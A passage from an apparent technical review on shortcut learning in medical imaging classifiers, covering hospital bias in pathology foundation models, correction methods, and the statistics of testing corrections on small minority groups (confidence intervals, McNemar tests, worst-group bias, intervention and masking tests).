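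*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found the problem in every model. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute involved in the study, says the hospital could be identified with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant tissue sample normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue. Correcting the embeddings without retraining the foundation model considerably reduced the risk of such errors but did not eliminate it.

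Zhang (2026, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*) also left the foundation model unchanged and trained a small adapter on its embeddings, using an adversarial network to remove hospital information. Zhang reports that disease classification stayed as good or improved.

Retraining the foundation model itself can go further. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten models and raised the average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. This index comes from Kömen and colleagues' benchmark, and its values are not comparable with the ratio above. The table shows five of the models, with separate results for lymph node images from the Camelyon collections.

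| Model | All images, before | All images, after | Camelyon, before | Camelyon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The Camelyon images came from five Dutch hospitals that supplied no data for the retraining, so the improvement carried over to new sites. Before retraining, Phikon-v2's embeddings clustered by scanner. Images from the three hospitals with the same scanner model formed one cluster, and the two hospitals with other scanners each had their own. After retraining, images from different hospitals mixed, and the clusters separated cancerous from normal tissue. The older Phikon improved much less, so the same procedure does not fix every model.

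Average performance on tests of gene expression and slide-level diagnosis also rose slightly. Filiot and colleagues work mainly at Waiv, the company that releases two of the retrained models, so independent tests would be useful. The index also applies to small squares of tissue, while a diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) begins to address this by testing four whole-slide models on prostate biopsies.

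### What plentiful shortcut labels can achieve

Müller and Berens compared corrections under favourable conditions, with a shortcut label for every training image. They drew their chest X-rays from a pool of 100,014 and their retinal scans from a pool of 59,756. In the X-rays, the classifier had to detect fluid around the lung, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In the retinal scans, it had to detect drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. The shortcut there was diffuse, a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail from the whole image.

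Rebalancing repeated images from the minority groups. Adversarial training minimised

L = L_disease − λ L_shortcut

so the embedding had to support the diagnosis while making the shortcut hard to predict. The remaining methods divided the embedding into a disease part, z₁, and a shortcut part, z₂, and minimised

L = ½(L_disease + L_shortcut) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. One version of D was mutual information. Another was distance correlation, which compares the distances between images in one part with those in the other and is zero only when the parts are independent.

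The shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUC on test images where the shortcut had no link to the diagnosis or the link was reversed. The fourth column gives a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy in predicting the patient's sex from the part of the embedding used for the disease; chance is 50%.

| Training | X-rays, no link | X-rays, reversed | Sex recovered, % | Retina, reversed |
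|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50 | 0.97 |

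On the X-rays, no method clearly beat rebalancing alone, because results varied by three to five points between training runs. Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with separated features works better, but the advantage for diagnosis appears mainly on the retinal scans. The X-rays show a clearer difference in the embedding, from which the patient's sex could be recovered 67% of the time after rebalancing alone and 54% of the time after rebalancing with distance correlation.

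That leftover information may affect how well a network performs at another hospital, since Yang and colleagues found that networks with less of it tended to transfer better. Müller and Berens did not test whether it does, because their reversed test sets came from the same collections as the training images.

The benefit also depended on how strong the shortcut was. On the retinal scans, clear gains appeared only once the shortcut matched the diagnosis in about 90% to 93% of cases. At 98%, the best methods raised AUC by 40 to 50 points on a 100-point scale. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Adversarial training without rebalancing did worse above 90%, where a correction is most needed.

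### With few labels

A team with 25 images in a minority group can't expect the same results from rebalancing, because a large network can memorise that few images. Separating disease features from shortcut features has the same problem, because the network still has to learn the difference from those 25 images.

Image files or hospital records often identify the hospital and scanner, so a team may have thousands of these shortcut labels without extra labeling work, even if it has few labels for drains or rulers. It can test how well a simple classifier predicts the scanner from the image embeddings of patients with the same diagnosis, and prefer a starting network whose embeddings make this prediction less accurate. If every diseased patient was imaged on one scanner, though, the scanner labels would only repeat the diagnosis.

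The team also needs to reserve one site that it uses for none of these choices. In *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) call a test fully external only if none of the development images came from its laboratory or scanner. If only the laboratory is new, they call the test partly external. They tune their prostate cancer system on separate sites and fix its design before testing it on the others.

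Their plan also allows for pathologists who may grade the same biopsy differently. A classifier can appear to fail at a new hospital because the local pathologists use different standards. One experienced pathologist regrades a sample of slides from every site to distinguish this from a real failure. A small team could do the same with a few dozen images, but this would reveal only large differences in grading.

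## How large must a test set be to show that a correction worked?

Suppose a correction raises accuracy in a minority group from 60% to 75%. To show this reliably, a developer needs about 85 images from that group if they test both versions of the classifier on the same images, and about 300 if they test each version on different images. If the group makes up 2% of patients, the developer has to collect about 4,250 images to find 85 from the group. With only 25 images from the group, the developer can confirm only very large improvements.

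### Why the minority groups matter most

On the worked example's 1,000 test images, the classifier that relies only on the marker gets all 950 images in the two large groups right, as would a perfect classifier, because the marker is present in those images exactly when the disease is. Only the images from the 25 diseased patients without a marker and the 25 healthy patients with one can show whether a correction has removed the shortcut. Another 1,000 images from the same hospital would add only 25 to each of these groups.

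Even much larger test sets can give imprecise results for a single category or group. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) examined ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. With 50,000 test images, a classifier's F1 score on a single category still had a standard deviation of about 0.055, because each category had only about 50 images. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that results for small test groups were often too uncertain to show whether a model treated groups differently, even after the smallest groups were left out. It concluded that a test set needs good coverage of each group at least as much as a training set does.

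### Confidence intervals for small groups

The Wilson interval is a good way to show how far the true accuracy could be from the measured one. If the classifier gets a share p of n images right, the limits of the interval are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 20 of 25 images correct, p is 0.80 and z²/n is 0.154. The middle of the interval is (0.80 + 0.077)/1.154 = 0.76, and the limits are 0.15 on either side, at 61% and 91%. The middle is below 80% because the formula pulls results towards 50%, more strongly in smaller groups. With 75 of 100 correct, the interval is 66% to 82%. (Ahsan and colleagues had 100 test images per group.)

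A corrected classifier that gets 20 of 25 images right could therefore be excellent or barely better than its original 60% accuracy. The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows as the test set grows, when the measured accuracy is 80%.

| Images in the group | Interval, % | Images to collect if the group is 2% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 61 to 91 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 71 to 87 | 5,000 |
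| 250 | 75 to 84 | 12,500 |
| 1,000 | 77 to 82 | 50,000 |

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, the Wald interval, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n). It fails when a small group has very high or very low accuracy. If all 25 images are correct, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the same flaw can make a statistical test report a difference between groups that is due only to chance.

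In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of confidence interval using 19 trained models on each of 12 medical classification tasks. They built a realistic distribution of scores for each model and task, so they knew the model's true performance. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets from each distribution and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With only ten images per test set, the Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

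The usual alternative is the percentile bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test images with replacement and recalculates the accuracy each time. It reached 91% with ten images, though the difference was negligible above about 25. An interval about 10 points wide typically required around 250 cases, which agrees with the table.

André and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis, needed about three times as many cases to become reliable as those for plain accuracy. The intervals failed mostly in test sets where some diagnoses were rare. An average over four groups is likely to have the same problem when two of the groups are very small.

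### Testing each version on different images

A developer also has to show that the corrected version is better than the original. The usual evidence is a p-value, the probability of measuring a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally accurate. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true difference is a stated size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

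For a rise from 60% to 75%, with each version tested on different images, the number of images per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

In the formula, 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two accuracies vary by chance, and 0.15 is the difference to detect. Each version needs about 150 images from the group, so if the group is 2% of patients, the developer has to collect 7,500 images per version, or 15,000 in total. Because the difference is squared, halving it to 7.5 points means each version needs about 640 images from the group.

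This happens when a hospital tests the original classifier on one year's patients and the corrected one on the next year's, or compares its own result with a published one. Developers who still have the original classifier can make a much better comparison.

### Testing both versions on the same images

When the original and corrected classifiers are tested on the same images, they give the same result for most of them. McNemar's test compares the number of images that only the corrected classifier gets right with the number that only the original gets right. The first count is the errors the correction fixed, and the second is the errors it introduced. The test leaves out all other images.

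If the correction made no difference to accuracy, each changed image would be equally likely to be repaired or broken, like a coin landing heads or tails. With b images repaired, c broken and m = b + c, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × Σ C(m, k) / 2ᵐ, summed over k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of m. Suppose a group has 30 test images, and the correction repairs six and breaks one. Accuracy rises by five images, or 17 points. The p-value is 2 × (1 + 7)/128 = 0.125, so a correction with no real benefit would produce a change this large about one time in eight.

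Two less strict versions of the test also give p-values above 0.05. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 7/128, from the exact p-value, which gives 0.070. The asymptotic version divides b − c by √(b + c) and compares the result with a normal distribution, which gives 0.059.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false alarm rates of these versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The exact version averaged 2.0%, so it is stricter than its nominal 5% and misses real improvements. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The asymptotic version exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact version. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, says that researchers often prefer mid-p for small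 and moderate samples. Developers should choose a version before seeing the results.

The number of images needed for 80% power depends on how many answers the correction changes as well as on the net gain:

n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²)]² / g²

Here d is the share of images repaired or broken, and g is the share repaired minus the share broken. The table shows four cases.

| Repaired, % | Broken, % | Net gain, points | Images needed | Images to collect if the group is 2% of patients |
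|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 85 | 4,250 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 155 | 7,750 |
| 42 | 5 | 37 | 25 | 1,250 |

These figures are for the asymptotic test. The mid-p test needs almost the same number, and in Fagerland and colleagues' calculations the exact test needed about a tenth more.

The third row assumes that the two versions make mistakes independently, with the original right on 60% of images and the corrected version on 75%. Testing both on the same images then saves only the second set of images. The saving is larger when the corrected classifier mostly agrees with the original, as expected after a small change such as a new last layer. Retraining the whole network may change many more answers for the same net gain.

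The net gain in the last row is as large as SpurCon's gain in the worst group on CheXpert. A group of 25 images can be enough to detect a correction that turns a failing classifier into a reasonable one, but it is far too small to detect a gain of 15 points reliably. If the correction repairs 20% of images and breaks 5%, the exact test on 25 images gives a significant result in the correction's favour only about 17% of the time, and the mid-p test about 27%.

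A significant result from such a small group also exaggerates the gain. With fewer than six changed images, the exact p-value can't fall below 0.05, even if the correction repaired all of them. The smallest significant gain on 25 images is 24 points, with six images repaired and none broken. If the true gain were 15 points, every significant result would overstate it.

A shortcut usually has two minority groups. A developer who wants to show a gain in both needs 85 images from each. With 80% power in each group, the probability that both tests detect a gain is only 64%.

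### Why worst-group accuracy comes out too low

Worst-group accuracy is misleading when the groups are small, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be low partly by chance. Suppose a corrected classifier is exactly 80% accurate in all four groups, and the test set has 25 images from each. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average 72%. It will be 72% or lower in about 63% of such tests, and 68% or lower in 37%.

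With 100 images per group, the lowest group accuracy averages about 76%. More groups make the problem worse. Labelling a second shortcut turns four groups into eight, and with 25 images in each, the average minimum falls to 68%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the same point about datasets with many small groups and suggests using the three worst groups instead of only the worst. That measure is steadier, but with four groups it would leave out only the best one.

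The bias can hide part of a real improvement. Before a correction, one group may be far behind the others, for example at 60% when the rest are at 98%. That group almost always has the lowest measured result, so the measured minimum averages about 60%. If the correction brings every group to 80%, the measured minimum averages 72%, and a true gain of 20 points appears as a gain of 12.

Conversely, a developer can mistake chance for improvement by choosing the group that scored lowest and testing it again on new images. If all four groups had a true score of 80%, the chosen group would average 72% on the first test and 80% on the second, a rise of eight points without any correction. Choosing the group before any testing, based on the known link between the shortcut and the diagnosis, avoids this problem.

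*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that chance inflates summaries of the differences between groups, such as the gap between the best and worst groups. The inflation is greatest when groups are small. In the example above, the average measured gap would be 16 points even though there is no real gap. Bootstrap intervals do not solve the problem, because they are built around a value that is already too high, and resampling a small group adds more chance variation.

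Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance in performance between groups, then subtracting the part that chance explains and the variation that bootstrapping adds. On a real income dataset, the unadjusted summaries showed significant differences between groups that disappeared after this adjustment. For four groups, it is simpler to report each group's accuracy with an interval and the number of images.

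### Choosing the best of many settings

Picking the best of many settings tested on the same few images tends to overstate that setting's accuracy. Suppose a developer tests 20 settings of a correction on the same 25 minority-group images, and each setting's true accuracy in that group is 70%. If the settings' errors were independent, the best score would average 86%, and the developer would see a 16-point advantage over the typical setting where none exists.

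Settings tested on the same images make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best score would average roughly 82%. Using more images also reduces the inflation, and with 250 in the group, the best of 20 independent settings would average about 75%.

An ordinary confidence interval does not account for choosing the best of several settings. If the best setting gets 21 or 22 of 25 images right, its Wilson interval is as wide as it would be for a setting chosen in advance, but it is too high. Choosing the setting on one set of images and testing it once on another fixes this. Delzer and Bender's validation scores were consistently too high when minority groups had only two validation images, which shows why the second set is necessary. Splitting the images this way leaves perhaps 25 of 50 minority images for the test.

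The same bias is harder to spot when a developer looks at the test result, changes something and tests again. Five such rounds amount to trying five settings, even if the paper reports only the last.

### Repeated training runs and repeated patients

Many papers train a classifier several times with different random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training images, so the standard deviation shows how much the results vary with those two things, but not how much they would vary with different patients in the test set.

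For example, three training runs might classify 74, 75 and 76 of the same 100 minority images correctly. The standard deviation across runs is one point, but the 95% confidence interval for the middle run is 66% to 82%. Averaging more runs would not remove the uncertainty from having so few patients, because every run is tested on the same 100.

André and colleagues treat the uncertainty of one trained model and the variability of a training method as separate problems. A hospital checking whether its corrected classifier is safe needs an interval based on the number of test patients. A researcher claiming that a correction method works in general needs to consider variation across both patients and random seeds, because a single training run may have done well by chance.

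Several images of the same patient add less evidence than the same number of images from different patients. The formulas above assume that each image is an independent case. But if a classifier misreads one X-ray of a patient because of an unusual chest shape, it will probably misread the next one too. When every patient supplies m images and the results of images from the same patient have a correlation of ρ, N images are worth about

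N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 100 images from 25 patients and a correlation of 0.6, that is 100/2.8, or about 36. A measured accuracy of 75% then has an interval of 59% to 86% instead of 66% to 82%.

McNemar's test can go wrong in the same way. Six repaired images from two patients are much weaker evidence than six from different patients, but the test treats them the same. The simplest solution is to use one image per patient, chosen before testing. To use all the images, a developer can instead bootstrap by drawing patients at random and including every image of each patient drawn, although even that interval is only approximate with 25 patients.

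### Uncertainty in the AUC

The AUC compares diseased images with healthy ones, so its precision depends mainly on whichever diagnosis is rarer. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives a formula for its standard error:

SE = √{ c(1 − c) [1 + (N/2 − 1)(1 − c)/(2 − c) + (N/2 − 1)c/(1 + c)] / [N²φ(1 − φ)] }

where c is the AUC, N is the number of images and φ is the share that are diseased. The 95% interval is roughly c ± 1.96 SE. With an AUC of 0.80 and 1,000 images, the margin is ±0.03 if half the patients are diseased but ±0.10 if only 2% are. Getting back to ±0.03 at 2% would take nearly 13,000 images, about 255 of them diseased.

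This is why Zech and colleagues' AUC at Indiana, which rested on only 39 pneumonia cases, was so imprecise.

The AUC over all images can also be high when a classifier relies on a shortcut, as with the marker reader's 0.95. A stricter test uses only the two minority groups, healthy patients with a marker and diseased patients without one. The marker reader would have an AUC of 0 on this test because it ranks every healthy patient above every diseased one. If a corrected classifier had a measured AUC of 0.80 on 25 patients from each group, the margin would be about ±0.12. That would be enough to show that the classifier no longer relies entirely on the marker, but not that the marker has no effect.

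### Showing that the correction did no harm

Removing a shortcut often lowers accuracy in the large groups, where the shortcut was usually right. Papers sometimes report that a correction caused "no significant loss", but the test set may have been too small to detect a loss.

Suppose that, in a sample of 100 images from the large groups, a correction fixes five wrong predictions and makes seven correct ones wrong. Accuracy falls by two points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.77 in McNemar's exact test). But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about five, so a serious loss is still possible.

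A non-inferiority test avoids this mistake. Before testing, the developer states a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept in return for removing the shortcut. The correction passes only if the confidence interval for the change includes no loss as large as the margin. With a margin of five points, the correction in the example fails because the interval includes losses of up to nine points.

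If the correction changes 12% of answers and truly causes no loss, about 380 images give an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. If it truly causes a two-point loss, about 1,040 images are needed for the same chance. The worked example has 475 images in each large group, which would be enough in the first case but not in the second. Still, a hospital can find these images much more easily than images from the minority groups.

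Choosing the margin is a medical decision. Losing five points of sensitivity for melanoma would mean missed cancers, which is worse than the unnecessary follow-up scans that the same loss of specificity might cause. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar margin for claims of improvement, because with a very large test set, a difference can be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter to patients.

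The same reasoning applies to the claim that a correction has closed the gap between groups. If the classifier gets 20 of 25 images right with the marker and 20 of 25 right without it, the measured gap is zero, but the true gap could still be about 22 percentage points in either direction.

### What published studies report

Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed the 221 papers on segmentation (outlining an organ or a tumour in an image) from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical imaging. Of these, 83.3% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but 54.8% gave no measure of variability and only one paper gave a confidence interval.

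For 77 of the papers, the researchers reconstructed the missing intervals with a formula that uses the average result to estimate how much results vary between images. They checked the formula on 56 earlier competitions. The median interval was 0.03 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while the median difference between the best and second-best method was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the second-best method's result was inside the best method's interval, so readers could not tell from the reported averages alone which method was better. The two may still have differed reliably, because methods tested on the same images can do so even when their intervals overlap.

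In the follow-up *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, which also covers diagnostic classifiers, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 126 classification papers from the same conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform other methods, but only 13% tested whether the difference was statistically significant. Among papers with a separate test set, the median test set size was 500 images, and the median gain in accuracy over the second-best method was one percentage point.

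They then estimated the probability that the second-best method was actually at least as good as the winner. As in McNemar's test, this depends on the number of images that only one of the two methods got right. The papers rarely reported that number, so the researchers assumed that both methods were right on 67% of images, the median in their own tests of five networks on 12 medical tasks.

For instance, if one method scores 75% on 500 images, another scores 74%, and both are right on 67%, then only the first is right on 40 images and only the second is right on 35. A split of 40 to 35 could easily be chance, and the probability that the second method is at least as good is about 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, that probability would be about 5%. Christodoulou and colleagues similarly conclude that showing a one-point gain requires a test set at least eight times the median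 size.

This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58%. These shares are approximate because only 43 papers gave enough information for the calculation. Some of the assumed overlaps between methods will also be wrong, but the researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with higher and lower overlaps.

Reported gains from shortcut correction are usually much larger than one point, which makes them easier to confirm, but they are often measured in groups much smaller than 500 images. For example, Deep Feature Reweighting's 70.8% accuracy in the worst group of Delzer and Bender's follicle images matches 17 correct out of 24, which has a confidence interval of 51% to 85%.

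### Sample-size guidance for external tests

An old rule of thumb is that an external test needs at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without, or 200 of each to check whether predicted risks match actual frequencies. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the patients. They recommend deciding how narrow each confidence interval has to be and calculating the number of patients from that.

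They illustrate this with a model that predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. About 43% were expected to. Estimating the AUC with an interval 0.1 wide takes 347 patients. The test also needs to check calibration, meaning that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should deteriorate. Estimating the calibration slope, one measure of this, takes 949 patients, so the test set needs at least that many.

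Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 external tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the apparent risk ranged from about 0% to 30%. A correction that changes the scores can disrupt their calibration, and a test this small would not reliably detect that disruption.

Rare outcomes need far larger test sets. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, applied the same approach to a planned model with an AUC of 0.7. An external test would need 416 patients for an outcome that affects half of them, 1,538 for one that affects 20%, and 18,839 for one that affects 2%. The 18,839 patients would include about 377 with the outcome. That many are needed because the test must compare the predicted and observed numbers precisely, not because of the AUC.

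*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2024) extended the guidance to measures that depend on a decision threshold. Developers also use these measures to judge diagnostic classifiers.

All this guidance concerns the test set as a whole, so a test set that meets it can still have too few patients from the minority groups. A developer who wants to check for a shortcut needs to repeat the calculation for each group. Even the old rule of thumb, applied to these groups, would require 100 diseased patients without the marker and 100 healthy patients with it. If each group makes up 2% of patients, that means collecting about 5,000 images.

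## What can be shown when the test set cannot be made larger?

When a hospital cannot find more minority patients, a developer can still use its plentiful ordinary images to test directly whether a shortcut affects the classifier's predictions. These tests can show that a particular shortcut still has an effect, or that the effect is small, but they can't show that the classifier recognises the disease in real minority patients. Showing that requires real cases, and a developer can learn more from the few available by choosing them deliberately and combining them with other data.

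### Changing the shortcut and measuring the response

An intervention test changes only the shortcut in an image and compares the classifier's scores before and after. Each image is compared with its own edited version, so differences between patients don't obscure the result.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used this test in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They had trained their networks on COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites, and on uninfected patients' X-rays from a single American hospital. Heatmaps highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which, so the researchers swapped the markers between one infected patient's X-ray and one uninfected patient's.

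The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the infected patient and rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient. (The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of disease.) A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, which would raise a predicted chance of 1% to above 99.9%.

Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's score, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of these lowered the infected patient's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the uninfected patient's score more. The marker itself must therefore have caused most of the change, rather than the cutting and pasting. But the p-values describe only one pair of X-rays, so a developer who wants to know how often markers matter has to repeat the swap on X-rays from many patients.

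The same method can test a shortcut that isn't an object. The infected patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the image, so DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders in an uninfected patient's X-ray to the top corners. The log odds rose by 6.57, again a larger rise than nearly all random patches produced.

An intervention test is worth doing even when a classifier has passed an external test. The COVID-19 networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, which exposed their reliance on shortcuts. But networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at the new hospitals, so a classifier that used these as shortcuts could still score well there.

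### No changes in 60 images

Suppose a developer erases the marker from 60 X-rays and the corrected classifier's diagnosis never changes. If the true rate of change were r, the probability of seeing no changes in n images would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately

r = 3/n

If the marker changes the classifier's diagnosis in none of 60 images, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on how often it does so at about 5%, so the marker could still decide the diagnosis of one patient in 20. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 images without a change. The images should come from different patients, because images from the same patient are not independent.

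Unlike a test of accuracy, this test doesn't need minority patients. In the worked example, the developer can erase the marker from 475 diseased patients' images and paste it onto 475 healthy patients' images. If the classifier's output doesn't change for any image in one of these groups, the upper limit on how often that edit changes the output is about 0.6%.

Measuring how much a marker changes the model's scores can reveal more than counting the diagnoses it changes. If a marker adds 0.3 to every patient's log odds, it may not change the diagnosis in any of 60 clear-cut test cases, but it will change the diagnosis for some borderline patients outside the test set. The developer should decide before testing how large an average change would be acceptable, then report the measured average with its confidence interval.

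Passing shows only that the edit doesn't change the classifier's output. A classifier that gave every patient the same score would pass. A classifier that passes may also ignore an erased marker but still respond to the scanner that usually goes with it. If the correction used edited copies, the classifier may have learned to handle that style of editing, so the test should use a different style. Feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactual images that a doctor accepts as real changes of diagnosis, can cover shortcuts nobody has named, but it depends on what the image generator changes.

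Images of real minority patients may also differ from edited images. For example, diseased patients without a marker may have milder disease, so a classifier can miss them even after it stops using the marker.

### Hiding the part that shows the disease

A masking test removes the evidence of disease from an image and checks whether the classifier can still make the diagnosis. If it can, it must be using something else. Researchers can run this test without knowing what the shortcut is, as long as they know where the disease would appear.

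In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks on full chest X-rays, on X-rays without the lungs and on X-rays with only the lungs. They used 93,203 images from PadChest and five findings, including pneumonia and fluid around the lung. They hid or kept either the exact lung area or a box around the lungs. The box matters because hiding only the exact lung area still reveals the shape of the lungs.

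Networks trained and tested on images with the whole box blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every finding, and the lowest was for pneumonia. A simple model given only birth year, sex and the X-ray view had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so the edges of the picture must contain more information than those three facts. For all five findings, networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs.

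Some of the information outside the lungs is legitimate, since an enlarged heart lies between them and fluid can collect just outside their outline. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read masked X-rays. In images with the lungs hidden, the resident identified only two of 35 findings, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were evidently relying mostly on information a radiologist would not use. The comparison is rough, though, because it involved one reader and images picked for their high, middling or low scores.

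A low score on images with only the lungs is harder to interpret, because the network was not trained on images with black surroundings, and these may have lowered the score. When tested on full images from another collection, NIH, the networks trained on the lungs alone had an AUC for fluid of 0.53, compared with 0.72 for networks trained on full images. However, these test images were also unlike the ones the lung-only networks were trained on.

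The same study shows how a shortcut can pass a masking test. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the diagnostic region in a photograph of the retina is the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.58 with the disc's outline hidden and 0.44 with a box around it hidden, both close to chance. It was 0.78 with only the disc visible. These results look like those of a classifier that uses the right structure.

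When the researchers then enlarged the visible area slightly for patients with glaucoma and left it unchanged for the others, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors instead compare the disc with the hollow at its centre. Hiding the disc had therefore removed both the shortcut and the evidence of disease.

A developer can run the masking test on a large ordinary test set before and after a correction. If the AUC with the lungs masked falls from 0.74 to nearly 0.5, the classifier has lost much of its ability to diagnose from the surroundings. The test can also detect a diffuse shortcut such as a scanner's contrast, which is present outside the lungs too. But even when the score is near 0.5, the classifier may still use the scanner's signature within the lungs.

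### Varying how much the network knows about the attribute

A network can encode an attribute such as age without using it for the diagnosis. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduced shortcut testing, which addresses this by training many versions of a network that encode the attribute to different degrees.

Each version has two final layers, one that predicts the diagnosis and one that predicts the attribute. During training, the program multiplies the attribute layer's influence on the rest of the network by a chosen number. A positive number makes the network encode the attribute more strongly, and a negative one pushes it to discard the attribute. Brown and colleagues trained five networks with each of 25 such numbers, for a total of 125 networks.

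They then froze each network and measured how accurately a linear layer could predict age from its embeddings. They also measured how sharply each network's true and false positive rates changed with patient age. If these rates change more with age in the networks whose embeddings predict age more accurately, age is acting as a shortcut.

For fluid around the lung in NIH X-rays, the correlation between the error in predicting age and the inequality was −0.22 (p = 0.016). It is negative because a larger error means the network encodes less about age. When the researchers made diseased patients 11.2 years older than healthy ones on average, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they matched the ages, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant.

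Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on matched ages had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade of life, while those trained on the skewed ages averaged 47%. Measuring only what the network encodes would have missed this difference. Rerunning the embedding detectors of Cajas and colleagues after a correction has the same limitation.

Brown and colleagues also studied acne, where patients were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other skin conditions. The classifier's performance varied strongly with age, but the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.075), and they concluded that shortcut learning was not the apparent cause. That conclusion is fragile because they counted a correlation of −0.22 as a shortcut in the X-rays, and the two values are too close to support opposite conclusions. The p-values also depend on how many networks they trained,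 so a few dozen more could have made the acne result significant.

For a marker, the second layer would predict whether the marker is present, and the developer would track worst-group accuracy. But all the networks would be tested on the same few minority patients, so training more networks would average out the random variation from training but not the chance effects of which patients are in the test set. Brown and colleagues warn that small subgroups can make the result misleading. The method also tests a way of training, not the particular classifier a hospital is about to use.

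### Collecting minority patients on purpose

If experts can check only 200 images, a random sample from the worked example's hospital would include about five from each minority group. If the classifier gets four of those five right, the confidence interval for its accuracy in that group runs from 38% to 96%. The developer can instead choose 50 images from each of the four groups, and 40 correct out of 50 would narrow the interval to between 67% and 89%.

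The plain average over such a sample no longer describes the hospital's patients, because half of the sample now comes from groups that make up 5% of them. Weighting each group by its real share fixes that:

overall accuracy = Σ π_g A_g

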